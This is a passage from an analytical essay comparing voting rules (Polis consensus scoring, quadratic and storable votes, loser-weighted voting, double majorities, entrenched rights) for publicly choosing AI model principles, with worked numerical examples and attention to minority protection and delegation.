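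Neither would have made it into the public's constitution. Anthropic and its partner took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the company's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both, or about 72% in one if the other was unanimous. (The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 92 more people than took part, but the score counts both groups equally whatever their size.)

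With that cut-off, 28 members of the group of 100 could block a principle that the other 972 people supported. Passing would be enough, because a "pass" lowers a group's agreement as much as a "disagree" does.

The strength of this objection depends on what happens when a principle fails. A model has to behave in some way, so if no principle passes, the developer's default applies. If the model currently writes one-sided political speeches on request, blocking a ban on them gives the ban's opponents everything they want. The score also does little to help a small group that wants a new principle, because the principle would need the large group's agreement.

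The result also depends heavily on how the software groups people. Suppose it split the same 1,000 people into two groups of 500, each with 450 people from the original large group and 50 from the small one.

| Groups | Score of the principle with 820 supporters | Score of the principle with 600 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 500 and 500, evenly mixed | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their vote. Something similar could happen to parents of young children on the tutoring question. If they disagree with others about tutoring but little else, the software may scatter them across several groups, where their objections would barely lower the score.

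The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% agreement in every group scores 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the number of groups depends partly on the order of events, because the software starts each calculation from its previous grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the new groupings are better, but a fixed cut-off is hard to defend if the number of groups is this uncertain.

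People with unusual views may also struggle to get their statements seen. According to Gelauff, the software's intended formula favours statements that early voters like. After ten votes each, a statement that every voter agreed with is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that every voter disagreed with, other things being equal.

Organisers could avoid some of these problems by fixing the groups in advance. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) used American discussions about the right to protest to test a rule that scores each opinion by its approval in the political group that likes it least. On the more divisive questions, fewer people found nothing they approved of on the final list under this rule than under a count of approvals. The rule usually did worse than rules that require representation, and it needs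 reliable data on people's politics.

One such requirement is justified representation. If 1,000 people choose ten principles, and any 100 of them all approve of the same principle, at least one of those 100 must approve of something on the list. The other 99 may approve of nothing on it, though stronger versions of the requirement exist. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that methods of this type can give minorities guarantees because no single statement has to please everyone. A list chosen this way works well for a report on public opinion, but its principles may contradict one another, and a model would then have trouble following them.

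Combining the Polis score with delegation could give a proxy a veto. If a proxy cast 100 identical sets of votes, the software would put them all at the same point on its map and might treat them as a separate group. Whenever the proxy disagreed with a principle, that group's estimated agreement would be 1/102, and the principle would score less than 0.01 however popular it was with other groups. To prevent this, organisers could form the groups from people's own answers before delegation opens, and count each delegated vote in the delegator's group. Delegators would still have to vote on at least seven statements themselves, because Polis leaves out anyone with fewer when it forms groups.

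### Strength of preference

Anthropic acknowledges that its experiment gave every principle the same weight, although some probably mattered more to people than others. Quadratic voting, the square-root rule from the Inclusive.AI experiment, lets people show how much they care when they divide one budget of credits among several questions. One vote on a question uses one credit, and ten votes use 100. Since each extra vote uses more credits than the last, voters have reason to cast many votes only on questions that matter a great deal to them.

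Storable votes are an older alternative. *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) describes them as a way to protect minorities across a series of decisions. People can save votes from some decisions and cast several at once on another, and each extra vote uses only one saved vote, however many they cast.

Suppose 100 people face ten questions, and each person has ten storable votes or 100 credits. The parents among them want a rule that an adult must be present when children use an AI tutor, and they put all their votes or credits into that question. The others oppose the rule but divide their votes or credits evenly among all ten questions.

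| Group | One vote per question | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 parents against 70 others | Lose, 30–70 | Win, 300–70 | Win, 300–221 |
| 10 parents against 90 others | Lose, 10–90 | Win, 100–90 | Lose, 100–285 |

Under quadratic voting, ten parents would win only if the others divided their credits evenly among more than 81 questions. A group with 1% of the voters would win only if its opponents divided theirs evenly among more than 9,801. Quadratic voting can therefore help a sizeable minority that cares strongly, but it hardly helps a very small one. To win, the 30 parents also have to give up any say on the other nine questions.

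A proxy can remove the parents' advantage. If the 70 others delegate to one person who knows what the parents are planning, that proxy can defeat the rule by spending 19 of each delegator's 100 credits against it. The parents won because their opponents had scattered their credits, which a shared proxy can easily avoid.

How the system counts a proxy's credits also matters. Suppose all 30 parents delegate to one parent in the group. If the system pools their 3,000 credits before taking the square root, they get about 55 votes instead of 300 and lose. Taking the square root for each delegator separately restores the 300 votes, but it also makes fake accounts more valuable. One person with 100 credits could divide them among 100 accounts and cast 100 votes instead of ten.

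Unequal budgets weaken the protection but don't remove it entirely. A company with 100 times as many credits as a parent can cast ten times as many votes, and with 90,000 credits it could match all 30 parents. With budgets like the unequal ones in the Inclusive.AI experiment, where a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens, the square root would reduce that fifth's share of the votes only to about half if everyone spent their whole budget on one option.

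### More weight for people who lost last time

Biard and colleagues propose a rule for two unrelated votes in a row. Everyone has one vote in the first. In the second, people who voted for the losing side keep their full vote, while each winner's vote has a weight, α, from zero to one. If α is one, this is ordinary majority voting. If α is zero, only the losers decide, a rule that Gersbach had proposed earlier.

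In the paper's example, four of five people vote for a project and one votes against it. In the second round, the loser has one vote and each winner has α votes, here 0.6. Biard and colleagues suggest that this gives the loser significant influence, but any three people can still outvote the other two, as they could with equal votes. The extra weight can change the result only if α is below 0.5, when the loser needs one ally instead of two. If α is below 0.25, the loser can outvote all four winners.

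The rule also gives people a reason to vote against a project they want. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev want the first project and Eva does not. If Ana votes against it anyway, it still passes by three votes to two, and Ana keeps her full vote. She and Eva then have two votes between them, and the other three have 1.8. If everyone is equally likely to vote either way in the second round, Ana's chance of being on the winning side rises from 69% to 75%. But if Ben does the same, the project they both want will fail.

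Biard and colleagues show that in equilibrium, just enough supporters of the first project vote honestly to pass it, and the rest vote against it. With 21 people and four real opponents, 11 people vote for the project and six supporters join the opponents. For this situation, the table shows how often someone who lost the first vote would also lose the second.

| Weight of each first-round winner | 21 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
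|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.7% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| 0 | 37.7% | 41.9% | 44.4% |

The protection is small even when the winners have no vote. If the six supporters had voted honestly, the four real opponents would each have lost again only about 31% of the time. In this model, reducing the winners' weight also never raises people's total expected satisfaction unless people dislike seeing others lose twice.

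These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to vote either way in the second round, which rules out a persistent minority. Suppose the same four people face the same 17 opponents in both votes, and everyone votes honestly. The four still lose the second vote unless α is below 4/17 (about 0.24), in which case they win. Biard and colleagues mention a related approach, perpetual voting, which considers all past decisions and aims to give minorities a proportional share of successes over time. That seems better suited to a long series of votes on a model's behaviour.

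Delegation would make it easier to vote for the losing side on purpose. Suppose a project has 70 of 100 votes, and one proxy holds ten of the 70. The proxy can vote against the project, see it pass by 60 to 40, and keep all ten votes at full weight for the next decision. Without a proxy, ten people would have to coordinate to do this. It is also unclear who has lost when a delegator wanted the project but their proxy voted against it. Organisers could ask delegators what they wanted, but delegators would then have a reason to lie.

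### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts. In Switzerland, for example, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons. A change to the rules on AI tutors could similarly require a majority of all voters and a majority of parents.

If the group of 100 in the earlier example were parents, the principle with 820 supporters would fail because only ten of them would be parents, while the one with 600 supporters would pass. A double majority is less demanding than the Polis cut-off that Anthropic used, since 51% support in each group is enough. Fifty parents would have to withhold their support to block a principle that everyone else wanted, compared with 28 under the Polis cut-off.

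Suppose a panel has nine members, three of them parents, and each member has an independent 60% chance of favouring option A over option B. A proposal passes if it wins a majority of the panel and a majority of the parents. Whether requiring both majorities helps option B, the position expected to have less support, depends on which option would change the existing rule.

| Proposed change | Chance of passing with a simple majority | Chance of passing with a double majority |
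|---|---|---|
| Option A | 73.3% | 56.2% |
| Option B | 26.7% | 18.0% |

A double majority protects a minority that prefers the current rule, such as parents who are content with the one on AI tutors, because that rule stays in force whenever a proposed change fails. If the minority wants the change, however, the second requirement makes an already unlikely victory even less likely. Parents who want a stricter rule on AI tutors would need two majorities instead of one.

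Double majorities, which require a proposal to win a majority of both the whole electorate and a protected group, can work with delegation if organisers count each vote in the delegator's group. A parent's vote should still count as a parent's when a child-safety researcher without children casts it. But if 100 of 1,000 voters are parents, a proxy who holds 50 of the parents' votes could then block any proposal with only 5% of all votes. A cap on delegated votes would therefore have to apply within each protected group as well as across the whole electorate.

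### Rights that no vote can remove

None of these rules reliably protects a very small group. Suppose 10,000 of a million people belong to a minority religion, and the other 990,000 want an AI model to refuse to help with that religion's texts. If the 10,000 are spread evenly across two opinion groups, the proposal has 99% agreement in both and a Polis score of about 0.98. Quadratic voting would not protect them either, and a double majority would help only if the organisers had listed their religion as a protected group.

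A developer could instead adopt the principle that *the model must not give anyone worse help because of their religion* and declare that no vote can remove it. The proposal would then fail however many people supported it. Most people might welcome such a right. The public's constitution in Anthropic's experiment included principles on equal treatment and protection against discrimination, so these had cleared the cut-off in both opinion groups. Preventing votes from removing one of these principles would matter if public opinion later turned against the people it protects.

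The main drawback of a permanent right is that a mistake in it is very hard to correct. Some participants in OpenAI's grant programme objected to models withholding answers. If a developer had made a broad version of that view a permanent right, no majority could have stopped a model from explaining how to make a weapon. The case for a permanent right is strongest when the right is narrow and losing it would do serious harm.

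Someone also has to decide what the right means. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, because both have to apply general language to situations that nobody foresaw. For example, if a model writes a sermon for one religion but adds a warning to a sermon for another, someone has to decide whether the second counts as worse help. If the company that trains the model answers such questions alone, it could weaken the right without changing its wording. An independent panel could rule on disputed cases instead.

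The right would also need to outrank the principles that people vote on. In its 2023 experiment, Anthropic did not specify how to resolve conflicts between principles and left the trade-offs to the model. A model might then treat equal help for all religions as one consideration among many.

Rights are the easiest of these protections to combine with delegation because they apply whoever casts the votes. Even a proxy with 60% of the voting weight could not pass the proposal on religious texts. Organisers should check proposals against the list of rights before delegation opens, so that nobody chooses a proxy for a vote that cannot take effect.
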